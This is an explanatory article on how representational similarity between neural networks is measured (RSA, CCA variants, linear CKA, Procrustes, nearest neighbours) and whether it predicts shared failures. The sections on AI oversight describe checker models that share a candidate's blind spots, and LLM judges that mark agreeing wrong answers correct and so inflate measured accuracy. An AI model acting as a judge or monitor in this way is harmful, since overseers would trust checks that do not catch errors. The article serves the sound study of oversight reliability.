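# Representational similarity between AI models and whether it predicts shared failures

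## Background: representations, failures and independence

Researchers can compare two neural networks, the systems behind today's language and image models, by giving them the same inputs and comparing their answers. They can also compare the numbers that each network computes on the way to its answer. Work of this second kind has grown since the mid-2010s, and it produces scores for representational similarity, meaning how alike two networks are on the inside. It is much less clear whether these scores help predict failures. Networks with more similar representations might fail on more of the same inputs, and whether they do matters to anyone who uses one model to back up or check another.

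### Layers, activations and the representation matrix

A neural network is a chain of functions. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾, where each f⁽ˡ⁾ is a layer and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Each neuron in a layer computes a single number for a given input, called its activation, so a layer with D neurons turns the input into a list of D numbers. This list, the activation vector, is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) likens it to a snapshot of brain activity in one region at one moment. The part of the network after that layer, often just one linear layer, turns the representation into an answer and is called the readout.

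A single vector is not much use for comparison, so researchers run a fixed set of N inputs, the probe set, through the model. They stack the resulting vectors into a table with N rows and D columns, called the representation matrix. With 1,000 photographs and a layer of 512 neurons, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 512 columns. Row 17 holds the layer's activations for photograph 17, and column 40 holds the activation of neuron 40 on every photograph. The columns are also called features.

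### Why the columns do not line up

When a second model processes the same photographs, row 17 represents photograph 17 in both matrices. The columns don't correspond in this way, because neuron 40 in one model is unrelated to neuron 40 in the other.

Swapping two neurons in the same layer of a trained network, along with all their connections, doesn't change its outputs, but it swaps two columns of its representation matrix. The order of the neurons depends on the random values that training starts from. Suppose one model represents three pictures as (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), and another represents them as (0, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 2). The first column is 2, 0, 2 in one model and 0, 1, 1 in the other, a correlation of −0.5, even though the models differ only in the order of their two neurons.

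Two models can differ by more than the order of their neurons. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note that a layer usually passes its activations X through a matrix of weights W. Multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix A and the weights by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, since XA·A⁻¹W = XW, so nothing downstream changes. What one neuron tracks in the first model may therefore be spread across fifty neurons in the second. The two layers may also differ in width, so their neurons can't be paired one to one. Researchers disagree about which of these changes a good similarity score should ignore. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should ignore rotations and uniform rescaling, but not every invertible map.

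The usual solution is to compare inputs with one another inside each model first, and then compare the models. In the toy example, both models place pictures 1 and 3 at distance 1 from each other, pictures 2 and 3 at distance 2, and pictures 1 and 2 at distance √5, so their tables of distances are identical even though the columns differ. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". If the probe set is words for animals, the comparison tests whether both models place "dog" near "cat" and far from "jellyfish".

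A score of this sort describes two models on only one probe set. Christopher Wolfram, who has studied representational similarity in language models at the University of Chicago, asked in the same article, "Who knows what would happen if you did some weirder dataset?" This limitation matters more when studying failures, because a probe set of ordinary inputs may contain few of the cases a good model gets wrong.

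### What independent failure means

A failure, for present purposes, is a wrong output on a particular input, such as a wrong answer to a question or a wrong label on an image. Two models fail independently if learning that one has failed on an input leaves the chance that the other fails on it unchanged. Put another way, the chance that both fail equals the product of their separate chances:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails)

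If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, each will get about 100 of 1,000 test inputs wrong. If their failures are independent, both models will be wrong on about 10 of the same inputs, or 1% of the total. If their failures are not independent, they could both be wrong on as many as 100 of the same inputs, or 10% of the total. Each model is 90% accurate in either case, so accuracy alone doesn't show how often they fail together. Correlated failure means that the models fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

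If a third model of the same accuracy is added and the three answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote, the vote is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. If their failures are independent, this happens on 2.8% of inputs (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they always fail together, it happens on 10%, the same error rate as a single model.

The overlap can also be smaller than independence predicts. Peter Bishop's 1995 survey of software written in several separate versions, *Review of Software Design Diversity*, uses the ratio of the actual rate of joint failure to the rate under independence. In the example above, this ratio can run from 0 to 10, with 1 for independence. Bishop describes pairs of faults in reactor-protection programs where one program could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so the two could never be wrong at once.

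AI models built by different developers do not necessarily fail independently. Decades ago, software engineers assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, and *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, under instructions not to discuss the work with each other. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 on a million random test cases. Every program succeeded on more than 99% of the tests, but two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Given the individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests.

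Part of the reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every model. Suppose two models never fail on the easy half of inputs, and each has a 20% chance of failing on any input in the hard half, regardless of whether the other fails. Each model fails on 10% of inputs overall. Both fail on 20% × 20% = 4% of the hard half, or 2% of all inputs, which is twice the 1% that independence predicts. More generally, if every model finds the same inputs hard, the rate of joint failure is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than independence predicts. They can be less common only if the models find different inputs hard, which Bishop notes could in principle result from different development processes.

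Knight and Leveson limit the conclusion of their 1984 experiment to their application. Bishop records a dispute over the use of students in place of professional developers. He also points out that the specification joins many conditions with a logical OR, so a program that computes one condition wrongly still gives the right output whenever another condition is true. Errors in different programs therefore tend to show up in the output on the same few inputs, even when the errors are unrelated. Bishop thinks this may make the experiment something of a worst case. This masking also means that errors inside two systems can follow a different pattern from errors in their outputs.

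### Who relies on failures not coinciding

The most obvious case is an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models, often by majority vote. Voting helps to the extent that the models make mistakes on different questions. In the benchmark paper *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, though.

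Getting second opinions from models is similar, except that a person combines the answers instead of a voting rule. Someone who gets the same answer from three models will feel surer of it, but how much surer they should be depends on how often the three are wrong together. On the forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies correlated at about 0.77, so the second and third opinions added little.

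Developers already use language models to grade answers, label training data and look for faults in other models' work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call the first two uses AI oversight, and they expect people to rely on it more as mistakes become harder for humans to find. A checker that shares the blind spots of the model under review will pass the mistakes that most need catching. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, describe this effect in grading, where a judge that agrees with a candidate model's wrong answer marks it as correct and so raises the candidate's measured accuracy. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, say that an extra reviewer with the same weaknesses adds "nominal redundancy"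 but no further line of defence.

### Why look inside at all

The straightforward way to find out whether two models fail together is to test both on questions with known answers and count the failures they share. This is enough when failures are common and answers are easy to check.

Testing for independence by counting shared failures works badly when failures are rare. If two models each fail once in 10,000 inputs, independent failures would coincide about once in 100 million inputs. Confirming a rate that low would take several hundred million inputs, each with a trustworthy answer. Butler and Finelli made this point about aerospace-grade software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that, in the range of reliability that life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written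 programs fail independently, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to accept it as an axiom.

Measuring the similarity of two models' internal representations seems to avoid these problems. It requires a probe set but no correct answers, and neither model has to fail. It also provides far more data, since each input produces hundreds or thousands of activations but only one right or wrong answer on a test. If two models process a wide range of inputs in nearly the same way, one might also expect them to process untested inputs similarly and make similar mistakes on them.

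Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, start from the premise that independently trained models tend to learn similar features, and that this gives them correlated predictions and common failure modes. They trained image classifiers to have dissimilar internal representations, hoping that the classifiers would also fail differently. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations may help explain why language models make the same mistakes. Both are hypotheses about why models share failures. Kim and colleagues did not compare representations themselves and based their suggestion on other people's findings.

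Computing a representation matrix also requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind most proprietary models do not provide. Goel and colleagues cite this as one reason to measure similarity from outputs instead, and Tieman and Markou work from output text for the same reason.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

The hope for an internal measure rests on two separate claims.

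- **Claim A:** models that are alike inside fail together.
- **Claim B:** models that differ inside fail independently.

B does not follow from A, though people often treat it as if it did. A implies that models that fail independently must differ internally, but models that differ internally might still share many failures for some unrelated reason. The table lists the observations that would count against each claim.

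| | The models fail together | The models fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| **Alike inside** | Fits both claims | Counts against A |
| **Different inside** | Counts against B | Fits both claims |

Two models could share nearly the same representation but have different readouts, and so draw different answers from the same internal information. This would count against A. Two models with quite different internals could still fail on the same questions, either because both learned the same falsehood from the same web pages or because those questions are hard for everyone, which would count against B.

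Theory does not guarantee either claim in general. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) studied two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, and found that networks can have similar representations without having similar functions, and vice versa. According to Klabunde and colleagues, if two models behave very differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But a similarity score usually covers only one or two layers on one probe set, so a high score does not show that every layer matches. A and B therefore each need their own evidence from experiments on real models.

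The two claims also differ in what happens when someone wrongly trusts them. Someone who wrongly trusts A will reject a pair of models that would have failed on different inputs, and will lose some money or accuracy. Someone who wrongly trusts B will add a second model as a safeguard, see a low similarity score, and believe the safeguard works when it fails on the same inputs as the first model.

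## What the similarity measures compute

Testing either claim requires a measure of how similar two models' internal representations are, and researchers have proposed many. Each starts from two matrices, X and Y, which hold the two models' activations on the same N inputs. The measures often give conflicting results for the same pair of models, mostly because their designers made different choices about which differences between X and Y to ignore.

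### Invariances as assumptions

An invariance is a change to a representation that leaves a score the same. Klabunde and colleagues sort the common ones by their effect on the distances and angles between inputs. Reordering the neurons, or rotating or reflecting all the points together, keeps every distance and every angle. Multiplying all activations by one positive number keeps the angles and multiplies every distance by that number. Adding the same vector to every input's representation keeps the distances. An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and squash others, so in general it keeps neither distances nor angles.

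Making a similarity score invariant to a change assumes that the change doesn't matter. This is hard to dispute for neuron order, which is arbitrary, but less clear for rotation. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) in which each axis runs between two opposites, such as "dark" and "bright". Rotating these embeddings would mix their meaningful axes.

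Even ignoring column order is a mistake at a model's output, where each column stands for a particular answer. If an otherwise perfect image classifier labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat", swapping those two output columns makes its outputs match a perfect classifier's. The two would therefore count as identical under a measure that ignores column order. Inside the network, researchers disagree most about whether a measure should ignore stretching.

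### Two models with two neurons each

Suppose two models process four photographs: a dog by day, a dog by night, a car by day and a car by night. Let x₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1) record the subject, with 1 for a dog and −1 for a car, and let x₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1) record the light, with 1 for day and −1 for night. Model X has two neurons with activations x₁ and x₂. Model Y has two neurons with activations 3x₁ and x₂.

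| Photograph | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dog by day | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2. Dog by night | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| 3. Car by day | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| 4. Car by night | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) |

On a plot, X puts the photographs at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and Y puts them at the corners of a rectangle 6 long and 2 wide. Both models separate dogs from cars and day from night, but Y separates dogs from cars by three times as much. Most of the measures begin by subtracting each neuron's average activation, which is called centring. Every column here already averages zero, so centring changes nothing.

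### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems' tables of distances between inputs. *Representational geometry* explains that neuroscientists developed it to compare brain regions, people and species, where matching individual units is difficult. The method became well known in 2008 through work by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and coworkers, which *Representational maps in the brain* describes. They showed humans and monkeys pictures of animate and inanimate objects, took brain scans from the humans and single-neuron recordings from the monkeys, and compared the two sets of distances.

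To apply RSA to two models, a researcher first computes the distance between every pair of inputs inside each model. With N inputs there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 photographs give 499,500 distances per model. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, point out that this table shows which distinctions a system emphasises and which it plays down. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances:

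RSA(X, Y) = corr(d(X), d(Y))

For the four photographs, the squared Euclidean distances are these:

| Pairs of photographs | In X | In Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different light (1–2, 3–4) | 4 | 4 |
| Different subject, same light (1–3, 2–4) | 4 | 36 |
| Both different (1–4, 2–3) | 8 | 40 |

The six distances average 5.33 in X and 26.67 in Y. The products of the paired deviations from these averages sum to 106.7, and the squared deviations sum to 21.3 in X and 1557.3 in Y. The Pearson correlation is therefore 106.7 / √(21.3 × 1557.3) = 106.7 / 182.3 = 0.585.

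This recipe assumes that only the relative sizes of the distances between inputs matter, so rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling either representation does not change the score. But RSA users choose which distance and which correlation to use. If the same six distances go into a rank correlation, which uses only their order, the score rises to 0.87. The "RSA similarity" scores in two papers may therefore not be comparable.

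### Canonical correlation and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares what the neurons in each layer can produce in combination. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, treat each neuron as the list of its activations on all N inputs, and a layer as the set of all patterns that weighted sums of its neurons can make. CCA looks for a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible:

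ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v

It then finds the next most correlated pair whose patterns are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until there are as many pairs as neurons in the smaller layer. The usual score is the mean of these canonical correlations, which ranges from 0 to 1.

In the example, X's first neuron gives x₁ and Y's gives 3x₁. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so these are perfectly correlated, and so are the two copies of x₂. Every canonical correlation is therefore 1, and CCA gives X and Y its maximum similarity score.

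Applying an invertible linear map to either model's representations does not change their CCA similarity. Raghu and colleagues defend this by arguing that the next layer can undo such a map through its own weights. Using CCA assumes that a pattern matters equally whether the layer represents it strongly or faintly, as long as a linear combination can recover it.

This is a problem when faint patterns are noise. Raghu and colleagues found that many low-variance directions in trained networks are mostly noise, and CCA would give each of them the same weight as the directions that carry the task. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), adds a step to remove them:

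1. Find the directions along which each layer's activations vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance.
2. Run CCA on what remains and average the correlations.

In model Y, x₁ carries 90% of the variance and x₂ carries 10%, so SVCCA's 99% cutoff keeps both and its score is also 1. If a stretch pushed a direction below the cutoff, SVCCA would drop it, so an invertible map leaves its score unchanged only when the map leaves the kept directions the same.

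Raghu and colleagues designed SVCCA to study how networks learn. They compared each layer during training with its final state and found that layers near the input settle first. They also found that an image classifier kept nearly its full accuracy when it used only the top 25 SVCCA directions of a 512-neuron layer. The original paper did not examine whether two networks make the same mistakes.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argued that the plain mean still underrates what two layers share. When they compared a layer during training with its final state, many canonical correlations kept changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off, which suggested that those patterns were unnecessary for the task. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the mean with a weighted one:

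PWCCA(X, Y) = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th canonical pattern found in X, and xⱼ is the vector of activations of X's neuron j. A pattern that accounts for more of X's activations gets more weight. Morcos and colleagues used the measure to compare networks trained on correctly labelled images with networks trained on randomly labelled images, which can only be memorised. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The unweighted mean gave broadly the same result, but it did not show that, in the final two layers, the networks trained on correct labels become more similar.

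Because the weights come from X alone, PWCCA can change when X and Y are swapped. The absolute values in the formula also make it depend on the orientation of X's neuron axes, so Kornblith and colleagues list it as not invariant even to rotations. For this X and Y, every correlation is 1, so the weights make no difference and PWCCA also gives 1.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues gave two reasons why a similarity measure should not ignore every invertible linear map. One is that such a measure cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Linear combinations of a layer's neurons can then generally produce any pattern of values across those inputs. Two such layers can therefore produce all the same patterns, so every canonical correlation between them is 1, even if one layer holds random numbers. They prove that any measure that ignores all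 invertible linear maps gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as inputs. Some convolutional networks, a common design for image models, have layers with more neurons than the training set has images.

Their other reason is that stretching affects training, even if a later layer could undo it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, learns fastest along the directions where activations vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar high-variance directions, and a score that ignores stretching cannot distinguish this from similarity in low-variance directions. This does not contradict Raghu and colleagues, who are right about what the next layer could compute, because Kornblith and colleagues are making a claim about what training tends to produce.

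Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA). Like RSA, it compares tables of relations between inputs, but it uses inner products, which are large and positive when two inputs point the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways. For linear CKA the table for X is XXᵀ, with one entry for every pair of inputs. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two models' tables, treating each table as one long list of numbers. Kornblith and colleagues show that for centred matrices it reduces to

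CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The tables in this version are neurons by neurons, which saves work when there are many more inputs than neurons.

In the example, x₁ and x₂ each have an inner product of 4 with themselves and 0 with each other. So YᵀX has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the numerator is 12² + 4² = 160. XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, so its size is √32. YᵀY has 36 and 4, so its size is √1312. Linear CKA is therefore 160 / √(32 × 1312) ≈ 0.78.

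If Y's factor of 3 grows without limit, x₂ becomes negligible relative to x₁, and linear CKA falls only to 0.71. A model that distinguishes dog from car but not day from night also scores 0.71 against X. So in this example, linear CKA ranges only from 1 for an identical model to 0.71 for one that has lost one of the two features, and 0.78 is near the bottom of that range.

Linear CKA gives the same score when a representation is rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly rescaled. Unlike CCA, it weights each shared pattern by its variance in both models. This weighting assumes that the patterns with the most variance are the ones that matter. Kornblith and colleagues also tried CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which can emphasise similarity between nearby inputs, and found similar results in most experiments.

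### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of points remain after one has been laid as closely as possible over the other. The researcher centres both matrices, divides each by its overall size so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, and rotates or reflects one to bring its points as close as possible to the other's. The distance that remains is the score:

d(X, Y) = min ‖Y − XQ‖, over all rotations and reflections Q

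Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, give a formula that avoids searching for Q. After the rescaling,

d² = 2 − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of XᵀY, the factors by which that matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. This formula also works for layers of different widths.

Model X has size √8 and model Y has size √40. Dividing the 12 and 4 from the CKA calculation by both sizes gives the singular values, 0.671 and 0.224. They add up to 0.894, so d² = 0.211 and d ≈ 0.46. The square and the rectangle already line up, so rotating one would not bring them closer, and the whole distance comes from their different shapes. The distance ranges from 0 for identical shapes to √2 ≈ 1.41. Ding and colleagues report the squared distance, which ranges from 0 to 2 and would be 0.21 for this pair,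 so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

The Procrustes distance ignores the same changes as linear CKA. Unlike CKA, it is a metric, as *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) notes, so if model A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. This is useful for sorting many models into groups. Kornblith and colleagues discussed the method only in an appendix, where they mentioned that other researchers had used it to line up word embeddings from different languages.

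The alignments a measure allows determine which differences between representations it ignores. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes a family of distances that includes both rotation-based and CCA-based comparisons. Allowing only rotations and reflections gives a Procrustes-type distance, and also allowing arbitrary stretching gives a CCA-type distance.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

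Every measure so far uses the relations among all the inputs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, wanted a measure that depends only on inputs a model treats as similar. They reasoned that the exact degree of similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

For each input, the researcher finds its k closest other inputs in X and its k closest in Y. If A(i) and B(i) are these two sets for input i, the score is

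average over all inputs of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

The score is 1 if every input has the same k neighbours in both models and 0 if no input has any neighbours in common. According to Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) in *Back into Plato's Cave*, unrelated models would score about k/N by chance, where N is the number of inputs, or roughly 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. They also point out that the score must reach 1 as k approaches N, since both sets of neighbours then contain every input. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with about 1,000 inputs.

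Huh and colleagues show that restricting the CKA sum to pairs of inputs that are close neighbours, and treating all those pairs as equally close, turns it into the mutual nearest-neighbour score. The score therefore ignores everything that CKA ignores, except that shifts affect their version because it compares directions from the origin without centring first. It also ignores how far away the neighbours are and which of them is closest. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a result that, if there are no ties, two models agree on their neighbours at every possible k exactly when they agree, for each input, on the full order of the other inputs from nearest to farthest.

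With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of the dog by day are the dog by night and the car by day in both models. The neighbours of the other three photographs also match, so the score is 1. This is weak evidence of similarity, since each photograph has only three possible neighbours and random choices would overlap by two thirds on average. With k = 1 the score isn't well defined, because the dog by night and the car by day are equally close to the dog by day in X. In Y the dog by night is much closer.

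Huh and colleagues say they turned to this measure after their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend towards similar representations. Their choice therefore depended partly on the trend they were hoping to find, though their reason for preferring the measure may be a good one.

### Why the measures disagree about X and Y

All the disagreement comes from the factor of 3. Rotating Y by any angle would not change any of these scores, and changing the 3 to a 1 would make them all perfect.

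CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA give 1 because they rescale each pattern to a standard size before comparing. Linear CKA and the Procrustes distance keep the scale. CKA sums the squared overlaps, so x₁ contributes 144 of the 160 in its numerator, or 90%. Procrustes sums the overlaps without squaring them, so x₁ contributes 12 of 16, or 75%. Differences in weaker directions therefore count for more in the Procrustes distance than in CKA.

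All four photographs are equally far from the centre in each model, so their squared distances contain the same information as their inner products. Linear CKA (0.78) and RSA (0.585) still differ because CKA also counts the inner product of each photograph with itself, while RSA leaves these out and measures each distance against the average distance. The inner product of each photograph with itself is 2 in X and 10 in Y. These are the largest entries in both tables, as they would be in any representation where the photographs are equally far from the centre, and they push the two tables towards agreement. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that under certain conditions linear CKA equals a version of RSA that corrects for correlations among the distances.

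Which of these scores is relevant to shared mistakes depends on the rest of the network. A readout with freely chosen weights could multiply Y's second neuron by 3 and tell day from night as well as X's readout does, so the CCA score of 1 is the relevant one. But if both models' activations also carry noise in proportion to their overall size, Y will confuse day and night more often than X, and the lower scores reflect a difference that could lead to different mistakes.

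### Matching layers across random seeds

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on real networks, because arguments about invariance don't establish which measure works on them. They trained ten copies of a small image classifier with the same design but different random starting weights (seeds). For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. They argued that a good measure should pick the layer in the same position. The test left out the last of the ten layers, so a random guess would be right about 11% of the time.

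| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression (predicting one layer from the other) | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without its denominator | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, better of two versions | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

PWCCA did no better than guessing, and plain CCA did much worse, which means it consistently favoured the wrong layers. Kornblith and colleagues tried several cut-offs for SVCCA, and none of them recovered the order of the layers. The third row shows how much one invariance can matter. The numerator of linear CKA, used alone, responds to the overall size of the activations, and dividing that effect out raises the score from 22% to 99%.

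The result is much weaker for Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on the encoders of ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, and every measure did far better than chance. Depending on where in each layer they took the activations, linear CKA found the right layer 74% to 96% of the time and PWCCA 87% to 96%. The difference may be due to the number of inputs. The translation test used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a layer has neurons, whereas a convolutional layer can have about as many neurons as there are images, at which point CCA fails.

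Ding and colleagues ran a stricter check on BERT, an earlier language model, using two copies trained from different seeds. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the copies' seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of its own network. CKA could distinguish the other copy's seventh layer from the fourth or tenth layer of the same network. The Procrustes distance could do this only for layers four or five positions apart. So PWCCA can find the matching layer within another network and still give a larger distance for a change of seed than for a change of depth.

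Both tests assume that corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds should count as similar. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about which differences matter, and Kornblith and colleagues accept that measuring similarity is ill-defined for this reason. Telling a network's third layer from its sixth is also a coarse task, since two equally accurate models that fail on different inputs may differ much less than those layers do.

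### The measures side by side

The table gives each measure's score for X against Y. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that raw scores tend to rise with a network's width and depth, so the ranges are only nominal.

| Measure | What it ignores | What it is sensitive to | Range | X against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (squared distances, Pearson) | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform rescaling | Relative sizes of all distances between inputs | −1 to 1 | 0.585 |
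| CCA (mean) | Any invertible linear map, shift | Whether each layer can produce the same patterns, strong or faint | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA | As CCA, if the map leaves the kept directions the same | Shared patterns among the main directions of each layer | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | Shift, uniform rescaling, any invertible linear map of the second model | Shared patterns, weighted by their share of the first model's activations | 0 to 1 | 1 |
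| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform rescaling | Mostly the patterns with the highest variance | 0 to 1 | 0.78 |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform rescaling | The overall shape, with weaker patterns counting for more than in CKA | 0 (same shape) to 1.41 | 0.46 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, neighbours' distances and order, all inputs beyond the k nearest | Which inputs are each input's closest neighbours | 0 to 1, with chance near k/N | 1 (k = 2) |

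## Where similarity scores mislead

Similarity scores differ by design, but they can also have unintended faults. Some faults make unrelated models look alike, and others make nearly identical models look different. Most of the known faults concern linear CKA, which researchers have used and tested heavily.

### Too few inputs for the number of neurons

Linear CKA can give a score of about 0.5 to two unrelated layers. It compares tables of inner products between inputs, and the diagonal of each table holds each input's inner product with itself, which is large in any model. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons whose activations are randomly +1 or −1. Each input's inner product with itself is exactly 1,000, while its inner product with any other input is typically around 32 in size, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. A second, unrelated random layer produces a table with the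 same diagonal and different small numbers everywhere else. With 1,000 inputs, the diagonal accounts for half of each table's sum of squares, so the cosine between the two tables, which is their linear CKA score, is about 0.5.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a general approximation from earlier statistical work. For N inputs and two unrelated random layers with P₁ and P₂ neurons,

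CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √((P₁² + (N + 1)P₁)(P₂² + (N + 1)P₂))

If both layers have P neurons, the formula simplifies to P / (P + N + 1), where N is the number of inputs. Two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons would score about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs, 0.29 on 10,000 and 0.04 on 100,000. Real layers should show less inflation, because the formula assumes equal variation in all directions, whereas their activations vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have neurons. Still, a score from 1,000 inputs is not comparable with one from 10,000, and scores are more inflated for wide layers than for narrow ones.

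Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 features. Uncorrected CKA rose with the number of features. By the formula, it should rise from about 0.07 to about 0.71 in this set-up. It approaches 1 only when both matrices have far more features than inputs. A corrected version, debiased CKA, stayed near zero throughout.

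They then compared the layers of two image classifiers with brain scans of people who had looked at the same 720 pictures. As a control, they shuffled the brain data so that a classifier's representation of one picture was paired with the brain's response to another. A score that measures how similarly two systems treat the same picture should drop sharply after this shuffle. Uncorrected CKA barely changed, while debiased CKA was slightly positive for the correctly matched scans and zero for the shuffled data. Gröger and colleagues build a calibrated score from the same kind of shuffle.

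Debiased CKA works as follows:

1. Compute each model's N × N table of inner products and set its diagonal to zero.
2. Centre each table with a formula that allows for the missing diagonal. If aᵢⱼ is an entry, rᵢ is the sum of row i and s is the sum of the whole table, the new entry is aᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(N − 2) − rⱼ/(N − 2) + s/((N − 1)(N − 2)). The diagonal stays at zero.
3. Take the cosine between the two centred tables.

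The corrected score can range from −1 to 1 and is near 0 for unrelated data. Kornblith and colleagues added this correction in an updated version of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that researchers have continued to publish uncorrected scores. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) also zeroes the diagonals, and it computes CKA in small batches so that the activations for a large probe set don't all have to fit in memory at once.

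The correction does not help CCA-based measures, which reach their maximum for a different reason when neurons outnumber inputs. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) left SVCCA and PWCCA out of their comparison of brain regions because the large number of measurement points per picture had inflated both scores.

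### Shifting a few inputs

Linear CKA can also fall almost to zero when very little has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed what happens when some of the inputs in a representation move together. Start with a centred representation X and make a copy. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs (the set S) where they are and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between X and the copy tends to

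ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

where D is the effective number of dimensions in X. D is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and equals the number of neurons if the variance is spread evenly.

The score falls because the move creates one new direction with far more variance than the rest. CKA weights patterns by their variance, so it compares X with a single pattern that records which inputs moved. But the move doesn't have to affect the rest of the network. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move, that layer's output stays the same.

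S can be a single input. After centring, moving every other input is equivalent to moving that one the opposite way, so it becomes an outlier. With 10,000 inputs, D = 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is about 1/9,999 × 1 × 10, or 0.001. A CKA score this low indicates unrelated representations, even though these two agree on 9,999 of the 10,000 inputs.

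Davari and colleagues checked the result on a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the last layer before the output, they moved the representations of one class of images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations quickly dropped to 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both sets with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered the score, but only when they moved it very far.

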